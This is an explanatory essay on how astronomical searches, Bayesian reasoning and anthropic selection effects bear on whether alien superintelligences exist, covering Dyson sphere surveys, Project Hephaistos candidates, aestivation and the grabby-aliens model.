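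If we observe one of the eight improbable outcomes, the Bayes factor is 10 to 1 in favour of the vague claim. Nobody used the claim to predict this outcome, and it gains support only because the outcome was even less probable under the rival. Vague claims about aliens benefit in this way from anomalies, results that current theories make improbable. Kipping and Wright compare this to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. Their examples include the supposed canals on Mars and, more recently, claims of an alien origin for fast radio bursts, brief flashes of radio waves from space.

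Even if the rival theory is correct, a large enough sample will include some improbable outcomes. Suppose we make ten independent observations. Nine come out as the rival theory led us to expect, and each favours it by 9 to 1. The tenth has a probability of only 0.01 under the rival theory, and someone who wrote a paper about it alone would report odds of 10 to 1 in favour of aliens. Multiplying the nine ratios together and dividing by 10 for the anomaly gives odds of about 39 million to 1 in favour of the rival.

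An anomaly also supports other vague claims. If "some undiscovered natural process did it" gives each of the ten outcomes a probability of 0.1, the anomaly supports it exactly as much as it supports the claim about a superintelligence. The anomaly is then a reason to doubt the current theory, but not a reason to prefer one vague claim over the other.

Natural explanations can also be too flexible. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) quotes a passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco* in which astronomers treat every emission as natural unless it is clearly artificial. They have so many theories that they can explain anything they observe, which makes it harder to prove that a signal is artificial. The paper suggests re-examining some current interpretations for this reason, though it says unrecognised evidence probably doesn't explain the Fermi paradox. A natural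 process invented to explain one signal needs the same scrutiny as an alien motive invented to explain it.

### What an escape clause costs

A vague claim is really a collection of more specific ones, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable each version was beforehand. If a superintelligence could be either quiet or loud, then

P(silence | superintelligence) = P(quiet | superintelligence) × P(silence | quiet) + P(loud | superintelligence) × P(silence | loud)

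This is why the defender in the earlier example gained nothing by adding that the superintelligence hides or never came. The addition multiplied the likelihood by five but divided the prior by five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains the general point, which the philosopher Colin Howson made. A theory with an added clause implies the theory without it, but not the other way round, so the longer version is normally less probable.

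Each new clause makes the claim less probable. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence builds no large structures, a 30 per cent chance that it sends no probes and a 50 per cent chance that it sends no signals. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 4.5 per cent. One broad clause, such as that the superintelligence has left the visible universe, would also explain why we see no structures, probes or signals. But it improves on the three separate clauses only if we have some reason to give it a probability above 4.5 per cent.

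*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* compares several explanations for why old civilisations don't seem to have left automated probes near us:

- No such civilisation arose close enough to reach us.
- They expand much more sparsely than we would expect.
- Their probes are here but are too faint for us to detect.
- Universal social or ethical constraints prevent even quiet probes.

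The paper considers the first explanation the cleanest because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to coordinate perfectly, keep a secret or all show the same restraint. That requirement is a good objection to the fourth explanation, but a weaker one to the second and third, since civilisations could spread thinly or build small probes without agreeing on anything.

### Does it matter which came first?

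Philosophers say that a hypothesis accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, explains that a theory can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity, but the theory still counts as having predicted the shift because Einstein doesn't seem to have used the shift to build it.

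Popper distrusted theories that could be adjusted to explain anything, and he counted Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis among them. He called a hypothesis ad hoc if it was introduced to deal with a particular difficulty and could not be tested independently. "The superintelligence is hiding" meets this definition unless someone can say what else we should observe if it is true.

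A stricter view holds that data never support a hypothesis built to fit them. Howson's counterexample is an urn containing an unknown mix of black and white tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and finds that, say, 30 per cent are black. The hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well.

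The urn example works because we already know how tickets are drawn and lack only one number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Worrall calls this kind of support conditional. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the pattern of light and dark bands it produces, but the pattern supports their figure only if they have other evidence that light is a wave. In the same way, someone who already believes in a superintelligence can use the empty sky to estimate how quiet it must be, but this gives nobody else a reason to believe in it. Worrall also mentions creationists who explain the fossil record by supposing that God drew pretty pictures in some of the rocks.

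### Why accommodation makes people suspicious

Even if accommodated data can be good evidence, scientists are more impressed by predictions. Peter Lipton's explanation is that people who need to fit an awkward fact are tempted to fudge. Chemists once believed that burning substances released phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Scientists are imperfect judges of their own theories, so it is useful to know that somebody adjusted a theory to fit the data, even though we could in principle judge the adjustment on its merits alone.

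Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem to overfitting. Most data contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters can fit the errors along with the real pattern, which makes it worse at predicting new data. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against this risk. One safeguard is a score developed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which takes the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a model and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters, so an extra parameter raises the score only if it increases that logarithm by more than one.

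The main observation about alien superintelligence is that we haven't seen any, and a theorist can adjust its supposed goals, abilities, location and age to fit. The problem, more than noise in the data, is that there are far more assumptions to adjust than observations to test them.

Roger White compares a theorist's methods to an archer's aim. If she chooses a theory without designing it to fit some data, and it fits them anyway, that is evidence that her methods are good at finding the truth. If she designed it to fit, the fit is no evidence of how good her methods are. Patrick Maher makes a similar argument with coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99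 tosses correctly by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is far more likely that this person has some method that works.

John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the difference. On this view, a theory of machine motives that implied a superintelligent AI would stay silent would deserve credit for its reasoning, even if its author already knew that the sky looked empty. A clause whose only support is the empty sky would be no better supported if it had been written in 1900.

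Dellsén argues that accommodation even has an advantage. Scientists who have made a prediction may be tempted to falsify data to make it look correct, while those who build a hypothesis around existing data have less reason to, because they can choose one that fits. This could matter in politically contested fields such as climate science. It hardly matters here, because the doubtful part of a claim about hidden superintelligence is the claim that it is hidden, not the data.

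### A superintelligence that nobody can detect

*The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint posted in July without peer review, makes undetectability part of its claim. Its abstract describes the Fermi paradox as a problem with our competence at detecting extraterrestrial intelligence, and attributes our failure to find advanced aliens to an "unconstrained transcension" that they have presumably undergone. Transcension usually means that advanced civilisations turn inwards or leave the visible universe instead of spreading through it.

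*Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses* similarly considers two cases. If extraterrestrials don't exist, there is nothing for us to have missed. If they do exist, we have a problem detecting them. The paper analyses the second case. Such an analysis may explain why we haven't found extraterrestrials if they exist, but it can't show that they do.

As with the remote version of the claim, we would be certain to observe silence whether every advanced civilisation had become undetectable or none existed, so silence can't help us choose between the two. It favours both explanations by 5 to 1 over the hypothesis of a superintelligence with only a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice.

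The supercivilization hypothesis rules out finding an advanced civilisation at work. If astronomers found one, supporters would have to give up the hypothesis or say that this civilisation wasn't advanced enough to have transcended yet. But the discovery would also refute the hypothesis that nobody is there, so it wouldn't favour one hypothesis over the other. To distinguish the two, supporters would need to say how long civilisations remain visible before they transcend, or what they leave behind.

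The futurist John Smart's earlier version is more specific. He proposes, according to IEET's *The Transcension Hypothesis*, that advanced civilisations may invariably leave our universe for places resembling black holes. According to the article, his proposal includes a series of falsifiable claims that will become testable in the coming decades. Naming a destination gives astronomers somewhere to look, but they would still need to know how an inhabited black hole differs from an ordinary one.

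*The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls a speculation scientific if we have strong reasons to think that future observations will support or refute it. A speculation is philosophical if it extends known science to answer a fundamental question but lacks that prospect. A speculation can move from one category to the other. When Giordano Bruno proposed in the sixteenth century that other stars had planets, nobody knew whether anyone could ever check. The idea became scientific as telescopes improved, and astronomers announced the first confirmed planets outside the Solar System in 1992. Transcension could also become scientific if its supporters specify something that a better instrument could find.

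## What searches of distant stars and galaxies rule out

Some claims about alien superintelligence imply signs that astronomers can look for. A machine that captures a large share of a star's light has to release nearly all of that energy as heat, however it uses the energy. If such machines are common, infrared and microwave telescopes should already have found some.

### Why large machines should glow

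Energy can't be destroyed, so a machine that keeps absorbing starlight must store the energy, send it away or get hotter. Any store would eventually fill up. The machine could send some of the energy away in laser beams or fast probes, but most uses of energy, including computing, turn it into heat. An object in empty space can lose heat steadily only by radiating it.

Better engineering can change the temperature of this heat but not the total amount. The greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, where T_hot is the temperature of its energy source and T_cold is the temperature at which it releases heat. If the source is sunlight at about 5,800 kelvin (K), an engine can turn at most 95 per cent of the energy into useful work when it releases heat at 300 K, roughly room temperature, and at most 99.95 per cent when it releases heat at 3 K. But if the work is computation,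 that energy also ends up as heat.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this heat around stars. A Dyson sphere is a structure, or more plausibly a swarm of separate collectors, that surrounds a star and absorbs its light. If the sphere is complete and its temperature is steady, it radiates as much power as the star produces:

L = 4πR²σT⁴

L is the star's power output, R the sphere's radius, T its temperature and σ a physical constant. A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance would be at about 394 K, a little hotter than boiling water. At 1.7 times that distance it would be at 300 K. Sunlight is brightest at a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometres, in visible light, while a surface at 300 K is brightest at about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A star inside a partial sphere would therefore look too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

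The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of a star, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a whole galaxy.

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how much energy a civilisation with a Dyson sphere would need to spread to other galaxies. In their scenario, machines dismantle Mercury to build solar collectors, then use the power to launch small self-replicating probes. About six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy within reach, or about four billion galaxies if the probes travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Drake had objected to Tipler that a single fast probe would need 10²² joules, but the Sun emits enough energy for about 38,000 such probes every second.

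Armstrong and Sandberg found that probes from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. Their calculation depends on probes that nobody has built, and it doesn't show that anyone would want to launch them. If builders did want to, the absence of probes in the Solar System would be evidence against their existence in other galaxies as well as our own.

### Galaxies full of Dyson spheres

The G-HAT project, short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology, looked for galaxies in which Dyson spheres surround most of the stars. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used images from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the sky in the mid-infrared. It covered about 100,000 galaxies that appear larger than a point in WISE's images. The largest previous search of this kind had covered 163 galaxies.

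The team estimated how much of each galaxy's starlight alien machines could be turning into heat at 100 to 600 K. They treated each galaxy as if it contained only old stars and alien waste heat. Real galaxies also contain natural dust that glows in the infrared, so the true alien share must be lower than the estimate. No galaxy's estimate was above 85 per cent. Fifty were above 50 per cent, and the team presumes that these are ordinary galaxies forming many new stars, though it did not rigorously check them all.

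Even if a search finds nothing, a small fraction of galaxies could still be occupied. If the fraction is f, the chance of finding none among N galaxies is about e^(−fN), which falls to 5 per cent when fN is 3. For 100,000 galaxies, this gives an upper limit on f of about 1 in 33,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The survey provides little evidence against much rarer builders, because if at most one galaxy in a million were full of Dyson spheres, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none.

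### Galaxies wrapped in artificial dust

*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki, 2016) argues that filling a galaxy with Dyson spheres could take too much material. Most starlight comes from stars much brighter than the Sun, and a shell of habitats at a comfortable temperature around a red giant could need as much material as the star contains. Machines don't need habitats or comfortable temperatures, so Lacki proposes a "blackbox", an entire galaxy hidden behind a screen of artificial dust. The grains could be tiny antennas that collect starlight, and he suggests that artificial intelligences might live in them. A blackbox would release its heat just above 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, because a colder machine extracts more work from the same light.

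A blackbox would glow in microwaves. Lacki looked for one in a catalogue from Planck, a satellite that mapped the background radiation, and found nine sources whose brightness changed with frequency in roughly the right way. Eight were familiar objects: four galaxies, a star cluster, two gas clouds and a star surrounded by dust. The ninth lies near a variable star and a filament of dust. Planck detected it at a frequency below 143 gigahertz but not at 143 gigahertz itself, where a blackbox would have been brighter.

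The search would have found about three million galaxies if somebody had turned them into blackboxes. After allowing for sources missing from the catalogue, Lacki concludes with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 galaxy in 810,000 is a blackbox. With a more cautious choice of data, the limit is 1 in 166,000.

He combines this with other failed searches and concludes that Type III civilisations are so rare that they "basically do not exist" in the observable universe. The blackbox search alone can't show that. By his estimate, 50 million galaxies would be about 6 per cent of those we can observe in the later half of the universe's history. At a rate of 1 in 810,000, there could still be about a thousand blackboxes among all those observable galaxies. He also relies on a calculation by S. Jay Olson for civilisations that spread from one galaxy to the next. Olson argued that if they were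 more common than about one per cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on each side, some would have reached us. That calculation doesn't apply to a civilisation that stays in its own galaxy.

Lacki lists several other gaps. Neither search covers heat at a few tens of kelvin, where natural dust also glows, or between 600 and 3,000 K, which would be too hot for living things but perhaps not for machines. Thin screens are also harder to find. The limit weakens to 1 in 30,000 galaxies for blackboxes that absorb about a tenth of the starlight, and to 1 in 800 for those that absorb a hundredth. A civilisation might also dump its heat into a black hole. Lacki's later paper *Sunscreen* (2018) gives a more cautious overall limit from such surveys of fewer than 1 Type III civilisation per 1,000 galaxies, with weaker limits for civilisations that capture only part of the starlight.

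These arguments hold only if aliens can't get around the laws of thermodynamics. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) treats the absence of galaxies that shine with alien heat as evidence that no technology gives easy access to "free" energy. But that conclusion follows only if there are advanced civilisations that would have used such energy. If there are none, no galaxy would shine this way even if "free" energy were easy to get.

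### Seven strange stars

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars near the Sun. The team began with about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or nearly 1,000 light-years. WISE had detected about 320,000 of them at both of its two longest wavelengths. The team compared the brightness of these stars with 220,745 models of stars partly hidden by spheres at 100 to 700 K, each covering at least 10 per cent of the star. About 11,000 stars matched a model closely enough to pass this test.

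Next they removed stars in dusty nebulae, stars that appeared to be young, and weak detections, which left 368. Images showed that 328 had light from another source mixed in and 33 had other faults. The last seven, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Suazo and colleagues say that brightness measurements alone can't prove that a Dyson sphere exists. Their model of a partial sphere is identical to a standard model of a thin disc of dust around a star.

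Distant galaxies are another possible explanation. WISE cannot separate objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy behind a star could make the star seem too bright in the infrared. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, and suggested that such galaxies could account for all seven candidates. They estimated the density of one suitable type of galaxy at 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square arcsecond. At that density, about 140 of the five million stars should have one within an arcsecond by chance, so it would not be surprising if a few passed every filter.

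*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) presents sharper radio images of the source beside candidate G. The source is the bright centre of a distant galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and it produces most of the candidate's excess infrared light.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked the other six candidates and three newer ones, H, I and J. They calculated where each star was when WISE observed it, compared that position with the centre of the infrared light, and searched deeper images for faint neighbours. They found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. They found no obvious contamination for candidates D and I, but a galaxy almost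 exactly behind a star would produce no measurable offset.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (July 2026, *Project Hephaistos*) still had no clear explanation for the excess infrared light of these stars as a group, but reported that the James Webb Space Telescope had revealed very red galaxies behind two of them. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026, *Project Hephaistos*) describe the telescope's observations of two candidates. The remaining cases are worth observing, but their infrared light could come from dust or background galaxies, which, unlike Dyson spheres, are known to exist.

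The 2024 search doesn't by itself limit how common Dyson spheres are, because its filters could reject real ones. For example, one filter removes stars that flicker, but very large collectors in orbit might make a star flicker. The search also started from a visible-light catalogue, which would miss a star hidden by a complete sphere. An earlier study of more than 100 million stars by the same project found that, in the most favourable case, at most about 1 star in 100,000 could have a partial sphere. If that limit held for a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the galaxy could still contain up to a million partial spheres.

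| Search | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | Galaxies that turn over 85 per cent of their starlight into heat at 100 to 600 K, if more common than 1 in 33,000 | Lower shares, other temperatures, rarer builders |
| Lacki | Galaxies behind opaque screens just above 2.7 K, if more common than 1 in 810,000 | Thin screens, warmer dust, rarer builders |
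| Project Hephaistos | Partial spheres around more than about 1 star in 100,000, in the best case | Complete spheres, low coverage, rarer builders |

None of these searches tests the bare claim that a superintelligence exists. A machine that used 5 per cent of the output of a star like the Sun would have about a trillion times the power that humanity uses, but it would cover less of the star than the 2024 search was designed to detect. These searches can count strongly against a superintelligence only if it would want far more power than that.

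### How much of the radio sky anyone has searched

Radio searches test a different hypothesis, that somebody is transmitting. In 2018 Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated how much of the "cosmic haystack" of possible signals several large radio searches had covered. Their haystack has eight dimensions, including a transmitter's position in space, its power, its frequency and how often its signal repeats. The searches had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it, comparable to the volume of a large hot tub relative to all the Earth's oceans.

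The probability that we would have found a signal could be higher than this fraction, because signals might be common, or a civilisation that wanted to be heard might pick a frequency that others were likely to try. The fraction also depends partly on what we choose to count as the search space. Doubling the range of frequencies would halve the fraction, although nobody would have searched any less. The fraction mainly shows that a lack of radio signals is weak evidence against a superintelligence with no particular reason to contact us.

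In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) reject Hart's and Tipler's conclusion that we are alone. They argue that researchers have barely begun to look systematically for probes and traces of past visits. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) says that we have not searched nearly enough to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. It adds that Dyson spheres and swarms may not last long once they fall into disrepair, so infrared searches may tell us little about civilisations that built them and died out.

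Astronomers can set some limits without searching for individual transmitters. Lacki notes that the sky's radio background is so faint that less than a hundred-thousandth of the universe's total light output can be going into radio broadcasts. This rules out most civilisations using their stars' energy for radio broadcasts, but easily allows occasional signals.

### Waiting for a colder universe

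A superintelligence might be capable of enormous projects and have a reason to put them off. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations are aestivating, a word biologists use for animals that lie dormant through a hot season. The idea relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T produces at least this much heat:

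E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. The minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and about a hundredth of that at 2.7 K. The universe will keep cooling as it expands. Sandberg and his colleagues calculated that a civilisation that saved its energy until the very distant future could perform about 10³⁰ times as many operations with it as it could now, so one that wanted to compute as much as possible would do very little now.

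An aestivating civilisation should try to stop natural processes from wasting the resources it is saving, so astronomers could look for unexplained shortages of such processes, for example less gas than expected escaping from galaxies. Finding that matter is lost everywhere at the natural rate would count against aestivators that control large regions. Ordinary starlight is weaker evidence against them than it may seem, because turning hydrogen into helium converts only about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy. A civilisation saving for the distant future might still be active now. Lacki points out that it has a reason to gather resources early, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach.

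In 2019, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected to the physics of the original calculation. They argued that it assumes a computer must transfer its unwanted entropy, or disorder, to the cosmic background. Today's universe also contains vast systems that are far from their maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer its entropy to those instead. It can use each bit of available order to erase one bit of error at any time, so waiting for the background to cool doesn't improve this rate.

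If they are right, a superintelligence that wants to compute as much as possible has no need to sleep. It could still sleep for some other reason, but supporters would have to explain that reason and why so many civilisations shared it. The original proposal was attractive because physics seemed to provide a shared reason.

### Quiet probes and modest technology

Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes machines that spread quietly and wouldn't need to wait. If they use small probes that need little power, surveys for waste heat can't provide evidence against them. A thorough inventory of small objects in the Solar System might, but only if supporters of the idea first say how large the probes should be, how many there are and where they would stay. A confirmed Dyson sphere would show that somebody builds on a large scale, but quietly spreading machines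 could still exist.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, explains the same silence without hidden superintelligences. He prefers the most mundane explanation physically possible, and assumes that technology everywhere reaches a limit somewhat beyond ours but far below Dyson spheres, and that a modest number of civilisations in our Galaxy are near that limit. He mentions claims that scientific papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, and the fall in US energy use per person since 1979, as possible early signs of a slowdown. He thinks that runaway progress in AI may never happen, or may affect the virtual world much more than the physical one. A superintelligence that used only a planet's worth of power could therefore exist in the Galaxy he describes without our noticing.

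Corbet must also explain why none of these civilisations has filled the Galaxy with self-replicating probes, which he attributes to boredom and fear. After meeting perhaps 100 others at much the same level, a civilisation would learn little from the next one and would still risk its probes turning on it. In a simple model with 100,000 civilisations, each would stop after exploring about 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

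He admits that this may be the weakest part of the argument. Hart's old objection applies, because the argument requires every civilisation to stop. If each of the 100,000 independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying on, the probability that all of them stopped would be about 1 in 22,000. Technological limits might apply to every civilisation, since they come from physics, but there is less reason to expect every civilisation to be bored or afraid.

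Corbet says he would be proved wrong by the discovery of an alien beacon, a Dyson sphere or other large-scale engineering, or an alien artefact in the Solar System. He predicts that astronomers will not confirm any of the Dyson sphere candidates. An empty Galaxy would lead to the same prediction, so a natural explanation for candidates D and I wouldn't favour his view over an empty Galaxy.

Radio leakage could distinguish the two. Corbet cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect leakage like the Earth's from up to 200 parsecs away. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through his model of the Galaxy, about ten would be within that distance. If all of them leaked as much as we do, the chance of hearing nothing would be less than 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 civilisations, which Corbet also considers, only about one would be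 in range, and the chance of hearing nothing would rise to about 35 per cent.

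## How our own existence limits what we can observe

Astronomers can find an expanding superintelligence only before it reaches the Solar System. If an unfriendly one had already arrived and used the Earth for raw materials, nobody would be here to observe it. If one is approaching at nearly the speed of light, it will arrive soon after its light does, leaving little time to notice it. Even a perfect search of the sky would therefore miss many superintelligences of this kind, and our survival may be weaker evidence about them than it seems.

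### Why survivors underestimate disasters

Most of the universe is close to a vacuum, and someone who landed at a random point in it would almost certainly find no star or planet nearby. We live on a planet because observers like us can't arise in a vacuum. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only observe situations that contain observers. The physicist Brandon Carter discussed such effects in 1974, and Bostrom wrote about them at length in a 2002 book. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) classes them with the other selection effects that scientists have to remove from their data.

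Milder versions of this effect occur in everyday life. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* describes two queues, one moving half as fast as the other. People who choose between them at random spend two-thirds of their waiting time in the slow queue, so at a random moment they will usually be in that one.

In 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom used the name "anthropic shadow" for a selection effect that hides disasters. The worse a past catastrophe was, the less likely it is that observers would have evolved afterwards to find traces of it. Ćirković had already described a toy model of this in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the probability that a catastrophe struck a planet during some past period, and Q the probability that observers evolved there in spite of it. If observers always evolve on planets that escape, the share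 of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose half of all planets suffer a catastrophe, and observers evolve on a tenth of those planets and on all the others. The catastrophe will then appear in the history of only 9 per cent of inhabited planets. If observers evolve on one in a thousand of the affected planets, the figure drops to 0.1 per cent. If a superintelligence dismantles every planet it reaches, observers can't evolve there afterwards. No observers would then find such an arrival in their planet's past, even if it had happened to 99 per cent of planets.

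In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom propose a limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes based on when planets form. This avoids the bias that arises because only survivors can make observations. If something had been steadily making parts of the universe permanently uninhabitable, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early, when more of the universe was still intact. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which would then be surprisingly late.

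Turchin (2018) reports in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that Bostrom and his colleagues think natural catastrophes of this kind are unlikely to happen more than once in a billion years. He applies the same reasoning to the arrival of an alien AI. Such a limit would make an arrival in the next century very improbable but would still allow many superintelligences to exist elsewhere.

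### How much warning we would get

A simple model shows how speed affects what we can see. It is only an illustration, because it ignores the expansion of space. A superintelligence starts at distance D from us and spreads in every direction at speed v. Its light reaches us after a time D/c, where c is the speed of light, and its front reaches us after D/v. The time between them is the warning:

warning = D/v − D/c

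We can also use the model to calculate how often we would see an expansion that has not yet reached us. Of the superintelligences that began expanding a time t ago, we can see those that started within a distance ct, and those that started within vt have already arrived. Volume increases with the cube of distance, so a fraction (v/c)³ of those we can see are already here. The remaining 1 − (v/c)³ are still on their way.

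| Speed of the front | Warning from one billion light-years away | Share visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 88% |
| 0.9c | 110 million years | 27% |
| 0.99c | 10 million years | 3% |

These shares hold whether superintelligences start at a constant rate or one that changes over time, provided that they are equally likely to start anywhere in space. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) obtains the same factor for our expanding universe by measuring distances on a grid that expands with space.

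Turchin concludes that we couldn't see a front moving at nearly the speed of light (c) before it arrived, but might see one moving at 0.9c. In the static model, our chance of seeing a front falls gradually as its speed increases. A deep survey that finds nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against conspicuous superintelligences that expand at 0.5c, but very weak evidence against ones that expand at 0.99c.

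### Which observers should we count?

If fast, unfriendly superintelligences were common, they would probably have destroyed us by now. Whether our survival is evidence that they are rare depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about our own existence.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in our reference class, meaning the observers we could have turned out to be. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that our existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like us they imply.

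The example at the beginning gave a superintelligence an 80 per cent chance of having arrived openly by now. Suppose it is unfriendly and destroys whatever it reaches, and that ten planets could each produce a civilisation of 10 billion people at our stage. All ten do so if there is no superintelligence. If there is one, it reaches eight of the planets before they get to that stage, and the sole survivors are two civilisations that see no sign of it in their own planetary systems.

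| Rule | Bayes factor for the superintelligence |
|---|---|
| SIA | 0.2 |
| SSA, with only civilisations at our stage in the reference class | 1 |
| SSA, with every observer in the reference class, if 10¹⁹ of them live under the superintelligence | 0.000000002 |

SIA gives 0.2 because there are a fifth as many people in our position if the superintelligence exists as if it doesn't. In the second row, everyone in the reference class sees an empty Solar System under either hypothesis, so seeing one doesn't favour either. The anthropic shadow depends on this kind of reasoning.

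A friendly superintelligence would leave all ten civilisations alive, and eight of them would know about it. Both SIA and narrow SSA then give a Bayes factor of 0.2. Under narrow SSA, an empty Solar System therefore counts more against friendly superintelligences than against unfriendly ones, the opposite of what some people conclude from silence.

The third row shows a problem that the physicist Ken Olum described in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004). He estimated that a civilisation spread across a galaxy like ours could have 10¹⁹ members, based on a billion suitable planets with 10 billion individuals on each. Even if nine out of ten civilisations were as small as ours, only about one individual in a hundred million would belong to a small one. Under SSA, it is then extremely surprising that we belong to a small one.

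Olum thinks large civilisations must exist somewhere, because the leading theory of the early universe implies that space is infinite. He considers ten ways out of the conflict and finds none of them fully satisfying. Four of them bear on superintelligence:

- Almost no civilisation may become large. Olum finds it hard to believe that all but one in a billion fail, but nine independent obstacles that each stopped 90 per cent of civilisations would be enough.
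- An advanced civilisation might be a single mind, and so add only one observer to the count. Olum replies that some civilisations could spread without changing what their individuals are like, and that even one in a billion would restore the problem.
- We could belong to a large civilisation without knowing it. That would help only if a significant share of its members were equally ignorant.
- Interstellar colonisation may be impossible for some unknown reason. A radical version of this idea is that we live in a simulation and the rest of the universe isn't there.

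Ćirković replied in *Too Early?* that the history of civilisations depends on how their galaxies have evolved. If conditions became suitable only recently, large civilisations may not have had time to develop. Another reply uses SIA, under which a world full of enormous civilisations gains as much support from having more observers as it loses from our being so unusual among them. A civilisation made up of a single superintelligence would raise Olum's problem only if the superintelligence's copies or parts counted as separate observers.

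### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use a selection effect to argue that expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", exist. A grabby civilisation expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and keeps them unless another grabby civilisation takes them. A civilisation like ours could not arise inside such a region and mistake it for empty space. An expanding superintelligence would fit this definition whatever had happened to its makers.

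We may have appeared earlier than most civilisations will. Carter proposed in 1983 that life has to pass through several "hard steps" to become a civilisation like ours, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times longer, so most civilisations should arise around long-lived stars in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, Hanson and colleagues place us among the earliest 1 per cent of civilisations for any number of hard steps they consider plausible.

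Their explanation is that there is a deadline. Grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which nobody can appear in an empty region. Civilisations that find themselves in empty space must therefore have arisen early. The model has three parameters, and the authors estimate each of them from something we already know:

- **The number of hard steps.** On planets that complete every step in time, the steps take equally long on average, however hard each one is. The Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four. The authors use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to 12 plausible.
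- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** The authors assume that we might soon give rise to one and that our place and date are typical for this. Our date then tells us roughly when such civilisations begin, even if our descendants never expand.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would appear as huge regions in our sky. We see none, so the authors infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. Anything close enough to be visible would probably have reached us already.

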